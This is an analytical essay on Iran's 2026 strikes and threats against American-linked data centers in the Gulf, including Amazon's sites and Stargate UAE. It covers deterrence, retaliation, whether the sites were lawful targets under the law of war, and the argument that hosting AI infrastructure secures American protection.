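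By April the Guards were giving a different kind of reason. They said they had carried out the Bahrain strike because the assassinations of Iranian officials had continued after they threatened to target American technology companies in response. They called the strike a warning and said they would destroy the company's presence in the region completely if the killings went on. In July they described their strike as a response to an American attack the day before on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in southwestern Iran.

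Iran was using Amazon to practice deterrence by punishment. Gulf governments had hoped that American data centers would act as a tripwire and deter Iran from attacking. Iran instead treated them as targets it could hit to punish Washington for crossing Iran's red lines. Data centers can't move and few people work in them, so Iran can punish an American company with little risk of killing Americans. There is little sign that this worked. The United States bombed Darkhovin in July, three and a half months after Iran's warning about Amazon.

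### Who answered

The White House, the Pentagon and the State Department do not appear to have publicly cited the Amazon data centers as a reason for striking Iran or penalizing it in any other way. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio affirmed the American commitment to the UAE's security, but he was referring to the country as a whole. Bahrain's statement on its March 5 consultations did not mention the data centers either.

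Amazon did not publicly press for a response. According to The Stack, it refused to answer questions beyond what it posted on its status page. Amazon also works for the Pentagon, and it had little reason to draw attention to that work while its sites were within range of more drones. With no public demand from Amazon and no American deaths in its buildings, the administration was under little pressure to single out the attack.

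The United States apparently chose not to cite the Amazon strikes as a reason for attacking Iran in March. The obvious explanation is that it was already bombing Iran on a large scale and didn't need another reason. But American officials did give specific reasons later in the same war. In July, US Central Command said it had targeted the Revolutionary Guards forces that attacked American service members in Jordan on July 17, and Trump vowed to punish Iran "many times over" for the deaths of three soldiers in Jordan and Iraq.

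The United States did not bomb Iran after the attacks on the Liberian-flagged Sungari in 1987 or on Abqaiq in 2019. Amazon's data centers were American property on foreign soil, and no deaths were reported there, so judging by those cases, separate retaliation for the strikes on them was unlikely.

An unannounced American response to the data center strikes would be hard to recognize. A strike on an Iranian drone base a few days after March 1 would have been an obvious response in peacetime, but during the war American and Israeli aircraft were hitting military sites every day, and a drone base would have been a target anyway. An attack on Iran's digital infrastructure would not stand out either because, according to RUSI, the two countries had already attacked it, both physically and through hacking. An American strike could also have been a response to other attacks in the UAE that week.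 Iran had fired at Al Dhafra, where American troops are stationed, and a drone had started a small fire at the US consulate in Dubai.

The UAE responded openly with diplomatic and economic measures. It closed its embassy in Tehran, withdrew its ambassador, revoked the licenses of five Iranian schools, began canceling Iranians' residency permits, and arrested dozens of money changers linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Anwar Gargash, the president's adviser, said any deal with Iran would have to include guarantees against further attacks and payment for the damage. The Emirati government presented these measures as a reply to Iran's whole campaign, which had also hit airports, ports, homes and oil facilities and killed civilians.

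The UAE also seems to have used force. On April 8, just after the ceasefire began, Iran accused the UAE of attacking an oil refinery on Lavan Island, off the Iranian coast. The UAE said its Mirage jets had taken off to intercept Iranian drones, but neither confirmed nor denied the attack. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE had struck Iranian infrastructure, including the refinery, with warplanes and drones. Researchers had also spotted Mirage jets and Chinese-made Wing Loong II drones over Iran, and the UAE flies both. On May 16 the newspaper also reported secret strikes by Saudi Arabia.

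These strikes were probably not retaliation for the attack on Amazon. The strike on Lavan Island came more than five weeks after that attack and targeted a refinery. By then Iran had also hit gas plants, oil terminals and the Ruwais industrial complex, which contains the UAE's largest refinery. If the Emiratis were retaliating for anything in particular, it is much more likely to have been the attacks on energy sites. The link to Amazon is even weaker for Saudi Arabia, because none of the damaged Amazon sites was in the country.

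The Emirati strikes suggest that a host state may be more willing to retaliate than the earlier cases implied. In the simple model, Iran now has reason to put the UAE's p well above zero, even though the UAE can do far less damage than the United States. But Abu Dhabi gave up part of the benefit by not admitting to the strikes. Iran evidently guessed who had bombed the refinery, but because nobody admitted to the attack, Iran could not learn from it which of its own actions had provoked it, or whether sparing the data centers next time would prevent another attack.

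## Whether the Amazon data centers were lawful targets

Iran said it attacked Amazon's data centers because they supported the American military. Whether that could make them lawful targets depends on the law of war, the rules on how states may fight once an armed conflict has begun. These rules bind the aggressor and the victim equally, so a target can be lawful even in an illegal war. Whether Iran had any right to fire at the UAE and Bahrain, and whether those states could lawfully respond, are separate questions.

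### The two-part test

The main rules on targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make "an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Anything that fails either condition is a civilian object, and nobody may deliberately attack it.

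The UAE and Bahrain are parties to the Protocol, but Iran, Israel and the United States are not. Iran is still bound by customary law, the rules that apply to all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In the main legal study of the strikes, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt treat the two-part test as custom, along with the rules on proportionality and precautions. The Pentagon accepts the same definition of a military objective in its law of war manual.

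A tank is a military objective by nature, but a data center can usually become one only through its present use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that an attacker who relies on future use needs reliable evidence that the enemy intends it. The attacker also has to assess each building separately. In March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept (2026). Such a list identifies the sites' owners, which is not enough to show that any of the sites is a military objective.

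The advantage has to be military, which rules out frightening investors or making residents feel the war. Using up the Gulf's air defenses, another motive RUSI suggested, is a military gain, but it comes from making the defenders fire, whether or not the building is destroyed.

The United States reads the first condition more broadly than most states do, to include objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. Schmitt rejects this view because nearly every productive business could then become a target. The view is also awkward for the United States because its companies own so much of the world's cloud computing. Even under this reading, Iran would struggle to show that Amazon's sales in Bahrain made any real difference to American military spending.

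### What Iran could have known

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. But this contract doesn't make every Amazon building a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt stress that to qualify as one, the particular data center must serve the military or be about to.

There is some reason to doubt that the US military used Amazon's Gulf data centers. The Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorizes an exception. Microsoft has Pentagon-only data centers in Iowa and Virginia, and Amazon has its own at undisclosed locations. But AI for fast-moving operations works better when the computers are nearby, so Klonowska and Schmitt think any American use of the Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing data.

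Military work for the UAE or Bahrain would also count, because Iran was in an armed conflict with both once it started bombing them. Their armed forces may have had more reason than the Pentagon to use a data center in their own country, but there is no public evidence that they used Amazon's.

An attacker can't learn much from outside about what a data center is being used for. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to the companies that provide it. Google's executives had worried that they would not be able to tell how the Israeli military was using their services. Satellite pictures could show Iran where the chillers were, but Iran would have needed a source inside the company or access to the network to know what the servers were doing.

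The prevailing view is that an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. No commander is completely certain, and how much doubt the law tolerates depends on factors such as the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. But the attacker has to make that judgment before firing. Iran said it attacked the data centers to identify their role, which it had to assess before attacking. If that is an honest account of what Iran knew, it is close to an admission that the attack was unlawful.

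Iran's later justifications are no better. In April it said it had hit the Bahrain site because assassinations of Iranian officials had continued. That sounds like a reprisal, an otherwise illegal act meant to force an enemy to stop breaking the law. Schmitt writes that customary law allows reprisals against civilian objects only under strict conditions, if at all, and only against the state responsible for the original violation. Bahrain did not carry out the assassinations, so a reprisal against it would fail that last requirement.

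In July Iran again cited the Bahrain site's support for the US military's use of AI. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reported that satellite images supported Iran's claim that it had struck the site. But the Bahrain region had been offline since April. Even if the site had been a military objective in March, it would have become civilian again when the military work stopped, unless Iran had good evidence that the work was about to resume.

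### What specialists concluded

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes because nothing indicated that the data centers were doing, or would do, military AI work. According to Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026), Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI thought the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful.

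Others were more cautious. Klonowska and Schmitt concluded that the public information did not allow a definitive judgment. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says there is a serious case for treating a data center as a military objective if it materially supports intelligence processing or targeting, but found no public proof that the Amazon centers did. Seven weeks after the strikes, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, still knew of no such proof (*Clouds of war*, 2026).

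The argument that the data centers were lawful targets for Iran rests on how closely the US military works with commercial cloud companies. Responsible Statecraft argues that the cloud hosting Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war, since the US military reportedly used Claude to identify targets. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data center supporting the Pentagon's cloud contract is targetable. But the military's data may have been processed on servers elsewhere in the same cloud, such as in Virginia, rather than in the Gulf.

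The strikes were probably unlawful. The lack of public evidence that the data centers had a military use proves little by itself, because any such use would have been secret. But Iran needed good grounds for treating them as military targets before it fired, and it has not published any in the nine months since.

The same test applies to strikes by Iran's enemies. American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to Moffet and Travers, who did not have enough information to judge those strikes. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, says one of the data centers was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. That link would help the legal case for hitting it. By October, lawyers were also examining Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centers, for example in *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt 2026).

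### When civilians and the military share a building

International law treats every object as either military or civilian. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* that it has no separate category for objects with both military and civilian users, which people often call “dual-use”. Most experts think that if any part of a building makes an effective contribution to military action, and attacking it offers a definite advantage, the whole building becomes a military objective, even if nearly all its customers are civilians. Schmitt holds the minority view that the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. On either view, separate buildings on one campus have to be judged separately.

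| What the data center is doing when attacked | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| Serving only civilians | No |
| Serving only civilians, while its owner works for the Pentagon elsewhere | No |
| Storing military data that also exists elsewhere | Usually, but the advantage of destroying it is small |
| Running AI for current military operations | Yes |
| Training or updating a model for use in those operations | Yes, while the work continues |
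| Nothing military now, though it once trained such a model | No, unless it is about to do more military work |

Amazon's data center in Indiana helped train Claude, which the US military later used against Iran. Klonowska and Schmitt say past training alone doesn't make a data center targetable. Kalpouzos says a data center could be targetable if it is now fine-tuning the model for military use, for example to classify objects better.

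The table leaves out a harder case: a company is training a general-purpose model that the Pentagon, along with millions of other customers, will probably use. An attacker could call the Pentagon's expected use of the model intended future military use. The defender could reply that the model might be delayed, fail or never run on a military system, so the advantage of stopping it is speculative. The defender has the better argument, at least until the military has committed to using that particular model. That argument weakens as armed forces adopt new models more routinely.

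### Banks, hospitals and payments

Even if a data center is a military objective, attacking it is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm, such as checking the target and carefully choosing the weapon and time of day.

Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers in a shared building counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that it doesn't, because they consider the whole building a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks it does. Iran would therefore find it easier to defend its strikes under the American reading of the law than under the ICRC's.

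Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers. That argument would protect almost any data center whose owner mixed military and civilian customers, so there is good reason to doubt that states would accept it. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, if Iran could have cut off the military users by hacking, the duty to take precautions might have required it to do that instead of bombing.

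An attacker must weigh harm outside the building if it is foreseeable and involves death, injury or physical damage. This would include harm to patients if an outage stopped critical medical services. Klonowska and Schmitt consider losing access to a bank account a mere inconvenience unless it leads to something like severe hunger. Much of the reported disruption in March, to banking apps, payments and deliveries, would therefore carry little legal weight, although it was what residents noticed most. Disruption to the software that runs desalination plants would carry much more, because the Gulf states depend on the plants for drinking water.

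The law of war also does not settle whether data counts as an object. If data does, the customer records that Amazon could not recover were civilian property, and Iran destroyed them as well as interrupting a service.

Backups reduce the harm to civilians, but they also reduce the military advantage of an attack. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies of military data still offers a definite advantage, but a small one that would justify less harm to civilians.

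The defending side must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest three for data centers: armed forces can stay out of commercial data centers, keep their work in separate buildings, or at least avoid sharing infrastructure with hospitals and banks. South Korea has its own defense data center, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modules that can stand apart from civilian servers. In October, Klonowska and Schmitt added in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risk to civilians in a war. Stargate UAE, for example, is more likely to be damaged in a lawful strike on Al Dhafra Air Base because it is nearby, though its location doesn't make it a military objective.

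### The right to respond

The right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter doesn't depend on whether the attacker chose a lawful target. Even if Iran had proved that every server in Amazon's buildings was doing military work, hitting them would still have been an attack on the UAE.

In March, Iran accused the UAE of enabling American attacks and demanded compensation, according to Reuters' *Iran seeks compensation* (2026). In a separate letter, it reserved its right of self-defense, according to Shafaq News' *Iran submits UN complaint over alleged UAE role in US-Israeli attacks*. The Gulf states said they had assured Tehran that their territory would not be used to attack Iran, as Cyprus Mail's *Gulf states request urgent debate at UN Human Rights Council* (2026) reported. If American forces did attack Iran from an Emirati base, Iran might have had an argument for hitting that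 base, but not for hitting a commercial data center in Dubai.

On March 11, the UN Security Council sided with the Gulf states by adopting *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions. The Council condemned Iran's "armed attacks" on the six Gulf states and Jordan and affirmed the right of individual or collective self-defense in response. It deplored the targeting of airports, energy installations and "critical civilian infrastructure", but did not mention data centers. It also did not authorize the use of force, though a state acting in self-defense doesn't need authorization.

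The Gulf states repeatedly asserted their right to self-defense. The UAE said it would defend its territory, people and "vital facilities" (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE Welcomes UN Security Council Adoption of Resolution Condemning Iran’s Attacks*, 2026), and it invoked self-defense again in May after reports of more missile strikes (Anadolu Agency, *UAE vows self-defense following reported Iranian missile attacks*, 2026). In the 14th of a series of letters to the UN, Qatar reserved its right to respond (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Qatar sends 14th identical letter to UN Security Council regarding latest developments*, 2026). In July, Bahrain's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that his country had endured 808 missile and drone attacks since February (Arab News, *Bahrain FM demands Security Council action after Iranian attacks*, 2026). By November, the Gulf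 Cooperation Council was demanding full compensation from Iran (Massoud, *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states*, 2026).

Governments named the specific issues they wanted the UN to act on. Bloomberg Government's *UAE Asks UN to Approve Measures, Including Force, to Open Hormuz* (2026) reports that the UAE asked the Security Council to authorize force to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Council members also condemned a drone attack on a generator at the UAE's nuclear plant in the *Security Council Press Statement on Attack at Barakah Nuclear Plant*. There seems to have been no similar request or statement about the Amazon data centers.

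Britain based its help on requests from the host states. On March 1 the UK Government (2026) said it was acting in the collective self-defense of "regional allies who have requested support". Its letter to the UN cited requests from at least three Gulf states, according to *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that* (Orakhelashvili, 2026). British aircraft intercepted drones and missiles, and Britain let the United States use its bases for strikes on missile sites in Iran.

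The interceptions were easy to justify, but the strikes were more controversial. The University of Birmingham's *UK Government’s legal position on UK’s involvement in the Iran crisis* argues that hitting missile sites inside Iran plainly exceeded the right of self-defense. Britain argued that force is lawful if it is necessary, proportionate and the only feasible way to stop an ongoing attack. That seems reasonable while missiles are still coming. Bombing Iran a month after a single drone hit a data center would be much harder to justify, because self-defense allows force to stop or prevent attacks, not to punish them. International law therefore permits deterrence by denial more readily than deterrence by punishment.

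The United States justified its actions differently from Britain, claiming in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) to be defending itself and Israel. It listed protecting regional partners among its aims and reserved the right to act later in their collective self-defense, but cited no request from any Gulf state.

If Iran hit an American-run data center after the war, the *Oil Platforms* judgment would make it hard for Washington to claim self-defense on its own behalf, though deaths might change that. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) says Britain could invoke its own right of self-defense if Iran targeted groups of British citizens in the Gulf because they were British. By the same reasoning, an Iranian attack aimed at American engineers would give the United States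 a better claim than one aimed at American chips.

A request for help from the host state would avoid most of these problems. A strike on Abu Dhabi is an attack on the UAE, whoever owns the chips, so the United States wouldn't have to prove that Iran meant to attack America. It would still have to show that the strike was grave enough to count as an armed attack, that Iran was responsible, and that the American response was necessary and proportionate. A public request would also make it harder for Iran to claim that the United States was using the attack as a pretext.

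## Iran's threat against Stargate UAE in April 2026

On March 31, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies that they would treat as legitimate targets. Their statement called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets" (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, 2026). The Guards said that from 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, the companies should expect to lose facilities for every further assassination in Iran. They also told employees to leave their workplaces and people living nearby to stay at least a kilometer away (TechRepublic, *Iran Threatens to Attack Apple, Google, and Other US Tech Firms*).

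Sixteen of the companies were American and two were Emirati, according to w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies, Trump says war objectives “nearing completion”* (2026). The list included the Emirati company G42, as well as Cisco, Oracle and Nvidia, so it covered at least four of the six companies behind Stargate UAE. On April 2 the Guards said they had hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain and an Oracle one in Dubai. By their own account, they began carrying out the threat within about a day of the deadline.

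### The video of April 3

The next threat came in a video from Ebrahim Zolfaghari, spokesman for the Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters, Iran's joint military command. The Guards control the headquarters in practice, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2026). Zolfaghari is a lieutenant colonel according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) and a brigadier general according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), but the difference matters little because he was speaking for the headquarters.

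Trump had been threatening to bomb Iran's power plants unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz. Zolfaghari said that if the United States bombed them, Iran would attack Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology, and "all similar companies in the region that have American shareholders". He said they would face "complete and utter annihilation".

The video identified Stargate UAE by cutting to a satellite image of the construction site, with a caption saying that nothing stayed hidden from Iran's sight "though hidden by Google". Zolfaghari did not name the campus in the remarks that news outlets quoted, but his spoken description also fits G42, because Microsoft owns part of it. That description depends on who holds shares in a company, so Iran could apply it to the campus whether or not OpenAI ever signed a lease.

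Iran had already published a list of 29 technology facilities in March, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), though TNW called the campus the first specific installation that the Guards had threatened to destroy. The video was new mainly because it linked one very large site to one action Washington had said it might take.

### Whether Iran has hit the campus

Trump set a deadline of April 7 and warned that day that "a whole civilization will die tonight". He then agreed to a two-week ceasefire and did not carry out the bombing.

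There are no reports that Iran has hit Stargate UAE since making the threat. In September, the Straits Times listed the three damaged Amazon sites but described the Abu Dhabi campus only as a potential target. Two people briefed on the project expected its first phase to continue.

The lack of an official report would not prove much by itself. According to w.media, Dubai's media office called Iran's claim about Oracle "fake news", then confirmed a day later that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building in Dubai Internet City. DW reported that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly downplayed or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes.

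Iran's silence is better evidence that the campus was not hit. The Guards announced their attacks on Amazon and Oracle, including one in July on an Amazon site that had been out of use for months, so they are unlikely to have kept quiet about hitting a campus they had threatened on video. Still, debris or a stray drone could have done minor damage to the desert construction site without anyone announcing it.

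### The campus as a hostage

Iran wanted to deter the United States from bombing its power plants, but its missiles can't reach power plants in America. It therefore threatened Stargate UAE, which was within range and which it thought Washington valued. Iran used the campus as a hostage, offering to spare it if the United States did not bomb the plants.

Stargate UAE is supposed to protect the UAE, because Iran expects the United States to retaliate if the campus is destroyed. But it can also protect Iran, if the United States holds back to avoid losing the campus. Both effects grow with the value Washington places on the campus, so making it more important to the United States does not necessarily make the UAE safer.

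The simple model shows this if the United States is treated as the attacker. B is now Washington's gain from bombing the power plants, p is the chance that Iran destroys the campus in return, and C is Washington's loss if that happens. Suppose the bombing is sure to succeed, B is 100, C is 50, and p is 0.5. The threat then adds an expected loss of 25, which is enough to stop the bombing only if Washington already expects other losses of more than 75.

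In April 2026, C was probably small. TNW repeated an unconfirmed report that the campus housed up to 500,000 Nvidia chips, but the site had no working capacity and G42's known license covered at most 35,000. An attack would mainly have destroyed unfinished buildings owned by an Emirati company. Iran may have hoped that the UAE would plead with Washington to spare the power plants. But in March, Gulf governments had been urging Washington to keep fighting.

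Iran also gave Washington little reason to believe that restraint would keep the campus safe. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* argues that a threat to hurt someone works only if he is also assured that he will not be hurt if he complies. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens complete and utter annihilation* (2026) reproduces a post that accompanied the video and unconditionally declared that all information technology companies in the region would be legitimate targets. Iran had also bombed Amazon facilities on the second day of the war, without waiting for an attack on its power plants. If Washington expected Iran to hit the campus anyway, it had nothing to gain by holding back.

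On the other hand, Iran had a reason not to attack the campus after threatening it. While the campus is intact, Iran can threaten it again whenever Washington considers a new escalation, and the threat becomes more serious as G42 installs more chips. Destroying the campus would end that leverage and might leave Washington freer to bomb Iran.

### Whether the threat worked

Trump called off the bombing four days after Iran released the video, but he had several other reasons to stop, so the timing alone doesn't show that the threat worked.

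The Strait of Hormuz was probably the most important factor in the ceasefire. About a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas passes through it in peacetime, and Iran's attacks and threats had kept many commercial ships away. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire* reports that this increased the pressure on Trump at home and abroad to find a way out. Oil fell back toward $90 a barrel on news of the deal. Iran agreed to let ships through, as Trump had demanded, so he could also say his threat had worked.

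The United States and Iran had been discussing terms before the video appeared. Pakistan delivered an American 15-point proposal to Iran on March 25, and by April 2 Trump was describing America's war objectives as nearly complete. The reported disputes over the ceasefire terms concerned shipping, uranium, sanctions and Lebanon, and data centers do not seem to have come up.

Iran had also threatened targets that would worry Gulf governments much more than an unfinished data center. In the same speech, Zolfaghari threatened energy companies across the region. People in the Gulf also depend on desalination plants for drinking water. On April 8, after the ceasefire announcement, Iran attacked Kuwait with 28 drones, and Kuwait said three power and desalination plants had suffered severe damage.

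| Possible reason for Trump's restraint | Evidence that would support it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Stargate UAE | Officials discussing the campus, or OpenAI or G42 lobbying for it, between April 3 and 7 | None |
| Protecting Gulf power and water plants | Gulf leaders warning Trump about their utilities that week | Iran threatened energy sites and then damaged Kuwaiti plants |
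| Reopening the strait and lowering oil prices | Talks that centered on shipping | Trump made reopening the strait a condition |
| Bluffing to get a deal | No preparations for the bombing | Unclear, but the United States did attack power infrastructure in July |

The clearest evidence against the idea that fear for the campus restrained Trump in April comes from July, after the fighting resumed. Such fear should have restrained him at least as much then, since the campus was presumably closer to completion. The New Indian Express' *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026) reports that on July 17 Iran acknowledged American "attacks on power infrastructure" for the first time. Iran's energy ministry did not specify whether the Americans had hit power plants, transmission lines or other equipment. Iran said the United States also attacked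 Darkhovin, an unfinished nuclear power plant, on July 20.

Trump then threatened to destroy a bridge or a power plant, possibly in Tehran, each time Iran fired at a ship in the strait. He made the threat shortly before receiving the remains of three American soldiers at an air base, according to Channels Television's *Trump Vows Tit-For-Tat Strikes On Iran Power Plants* (2026). There is no sign that the risk to Stargate UAE influenced him.

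The United States had therefore at least partly met Iran's condition for attacking the campus, but Iran retaliated elsewhere. It hit a power and water plant in Kuwait (Pandey, 2026, *US Bombs Iranian Infrastructure; Tehran Hits Kuwait Power Plant In Retaliation*). After the attack on Darkhovin, the Guards said they had struck Amazon's site in Bahrain. Majid Mousavi, a senior officer in the Guards' air arm, also threatened to cut off electricity to America's allies, without naming any countries, if the United States attacked bridges or power plants (*Iransk offiser truer med gjengjeldelse dersom USA angriper kraftverk*, in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad).

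Iran may have been bluffing when it threatened Stargate UAE. It may also have been holding back an attack on the campus to use in response to a much larger American attack on its electricity supply. It may have doubted that its drones would get through, or wanted to avoid another Emirati air strike like the one on Lavan Island. Or it may have preferred to respond to an attack on its power supply by striking power facilities, because the United States would easily understand the connection. Records of Iranian planning could help show which explanation is right, as could Iran's behavior if the United States destroyed a major power plant near Tehran.

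That test could still come. *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early December Trump ruled out any further agreement with Iran.

### The insurance argument

Just before the war, Semafor described the Gulf as betting that Washington would back its security if the region became a critical partner to companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies".

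Semafor called the argument untested and pointed out that Qatar and Saudi Arabia had arguably obtained their American security commitments through ordinary lobbying, not investment pledges. The UAE's experience adds to the doubt, because its AI campus did not bring it a firm American promise of defense.

The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that the presence of American technology companies would deter Iranian drone attacks. Iran attacked Amazon almost immediately, and it put G42 on a list of mostly American companies. The war provides much less evidence about whether Washington would defend a country because of its data centers, since American forces were already fighting Iran. The argument that it would is also about future dependence, and in early 2026 American AI companies did not yet depend on the Gulf for much computing power.

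Research on troops gives another reason for doubt. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that small forces stationed abroad often fail to deter, because an attacker may achieve its aim before reinforcements arrive and the deaths of a few soldiers may not bring their country into a war. In survey experiments reported in *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found at most weak support for the idea that the deaths of American troops stationed abroad make Americans much more willing to fight.

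If soldiers are an unreliable tripwire, servers are probably a worse one. A drone can destroy a data hall within seconds, so reinforcements could help only against the next attack. Reiter and Poast's argument favors forces large enough to affect the fighting, which at a data center would mean air defenses.

But surveys can't show how a president would act, and Trump has responded more forcefully to American deaths than to damaged property. A data center with many American engineers on site might therefore be a better tripwire than an automated one. Threatening it would also give Iran more leverage, and a company that sent more staff there to deter Iran would be putting them in danger.

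### Compute, oil and the silicon shield

Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin of CSIS argue more broadly that if computing power becomes as important as oil, it will bind Washington to the Gulf much more tightly than current American policy recognizes. Their argument does not depend on any single building acting as a tripwire. Data centers used 4.4 percent of America's electricity in 2023, and forecasters expected that share to triple by 2028, so American companies would rely more and more on Gulf energy while the Gulf relied on American chips.

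The comparison with oil helps explain why this might happen, but Washington could depend on the Gulf less for compute than it did for oil. Oil companies have to drill where the oil is, while an AI company can build in Texas, Norway or India if it can get power and permits, and it can take a copy of its model with it. Yacoubian and Zabin themselves note that compute has no single geographic point where one country can capture it. Washington will depend on the Gulf only as long as building elsewhere remains slower or more expensive.

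Washington's ties to a region also don't determine what it does there. As war approached, Yacoubian and Zabin urged the Trump administration to consider attacks on the Gulf's AI infrastructure among the possible consequences of war. The United States still went to war, which suggests that its interest in Gulf computing was not yet large enough to prevent a war that put the data centers at risk. But this is weak evidence of how Washington would act if several gigawatts of data centers were running there.

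Taiwan is the usual example of technology protecting a country. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. In *Silicon Shield* (2001), the journalist Craig Addison argued that the world's dependence on Taiwan's electronics industry helps protect the island from a Chinese attack. An attack that cut off the supply would damage China's own economy and give the United States a strong reason to intervene.

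Only the part of that argument about American dependence could apply to Stargate UAE. China buys Taiwanese chips, but Iran, under sanctions and blockade, gets nothing from an AI campus in Abu Dhabi and would lose nothing directly if it were destroyed. The United States also depends less on Stargate UAE than on Taiwan. The companies that use Taiwan's most advanced factories have few alternatives, whereas OpenAI was already running its models in other data centers while G42 was still building the campus.

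China also wants to rule Taiwan, so it has some reason to preserve what is there. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed using this to deter an invasion. Taiwan would threaten to destroy its own leading chip factories, which China needs, so that conquest would bring China an economic disaster. The UAE could not deter Iran by promising to wreck the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, because the campus was something that the UAE's partner wanted and Iran did not need.

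The war in the Gulf is therefore poor evidence about whether Taiwan's silicon shield works. China has not invaded Taiwan, but the chip factories are only one possible reason. Others include American military power, the difficulty of crossing the strait and the economic cost of any large war.

### Whether American ties attract attacks

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* takes almost the opposite view from Cook. Washington required G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to phase out Huawei hardware and divest from Chinese technology in return for American chips, which the article calls a loyalty test. It argues that the Gulf states became part of American strategic infrastructure by accepting these terms, and that Iran attacked for that reason. On this view, the Guards put G42 on their list because it had sided with the United States.

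Iran's statements support much of this. The Guards said they were choosing companies for their alleged role in American and Israeli killings, and Zolfaghari mentioned American shareholders in his threat. The article's claim that the American military used the Gulf sites remains unproven, but Iran could have attacked them because it believed the claim, or simply because Amazon is American.

The article also points out that Iran did not target Chinese data centers in the Gulf. This fits the argument, but there were probably few to hit. One known Huawei site is in Riyadh, and Iran fired far less at Saudi Arabia than at the UAE. A fair comparison would need similar Chinese and American data centers in the same city, and would have to account for size, since Iran might prefer to hit whichever served more people.

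Joseph Farsakh of CSIS writes that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely than the UAE. The UAE had tied itself most openly to the United States and Israel, while the other three hedged more. The UAE's ties with Israel could explain the difference even if AI played no part. Hedging also gave Kuwait only limited protection, since Iran hit its power and water plants in both April and July.

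American ties probably made particular data centers more attractive to Iran, but the UAE could not have escaped the war by refusing to host OpenAI. Iran also attacked Emirati airports, ports and oil facilities that had little to do with American AI. If Amazon's data centers had not been there, Iran might have used the same drones on some of these other targets.

American tenants could attract attacks in wartime and still discourage them in peacetime. Iran was already under American attack during the war, but in peacetime a strike on Stargate UAE could provoke an American attack that Iran would otherwise avoid. The events of 2026 provide good evidence about the wartime effect and almost none about the peacetime one.

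### Whether Iran scared off investors

An attack can also succeed by making companies unwilling to build. Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, argued in May that Iran had failed to do this because the Gulf's advantages in energy, location and money had not changed. Requests from South Asia take 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach the Gulf and return, compared with 150 to 200 for the American East Coast. Most importantly, Gulf governments were paying for much of the construction themselves and could accept losses that would alarm ordinary shareholders.

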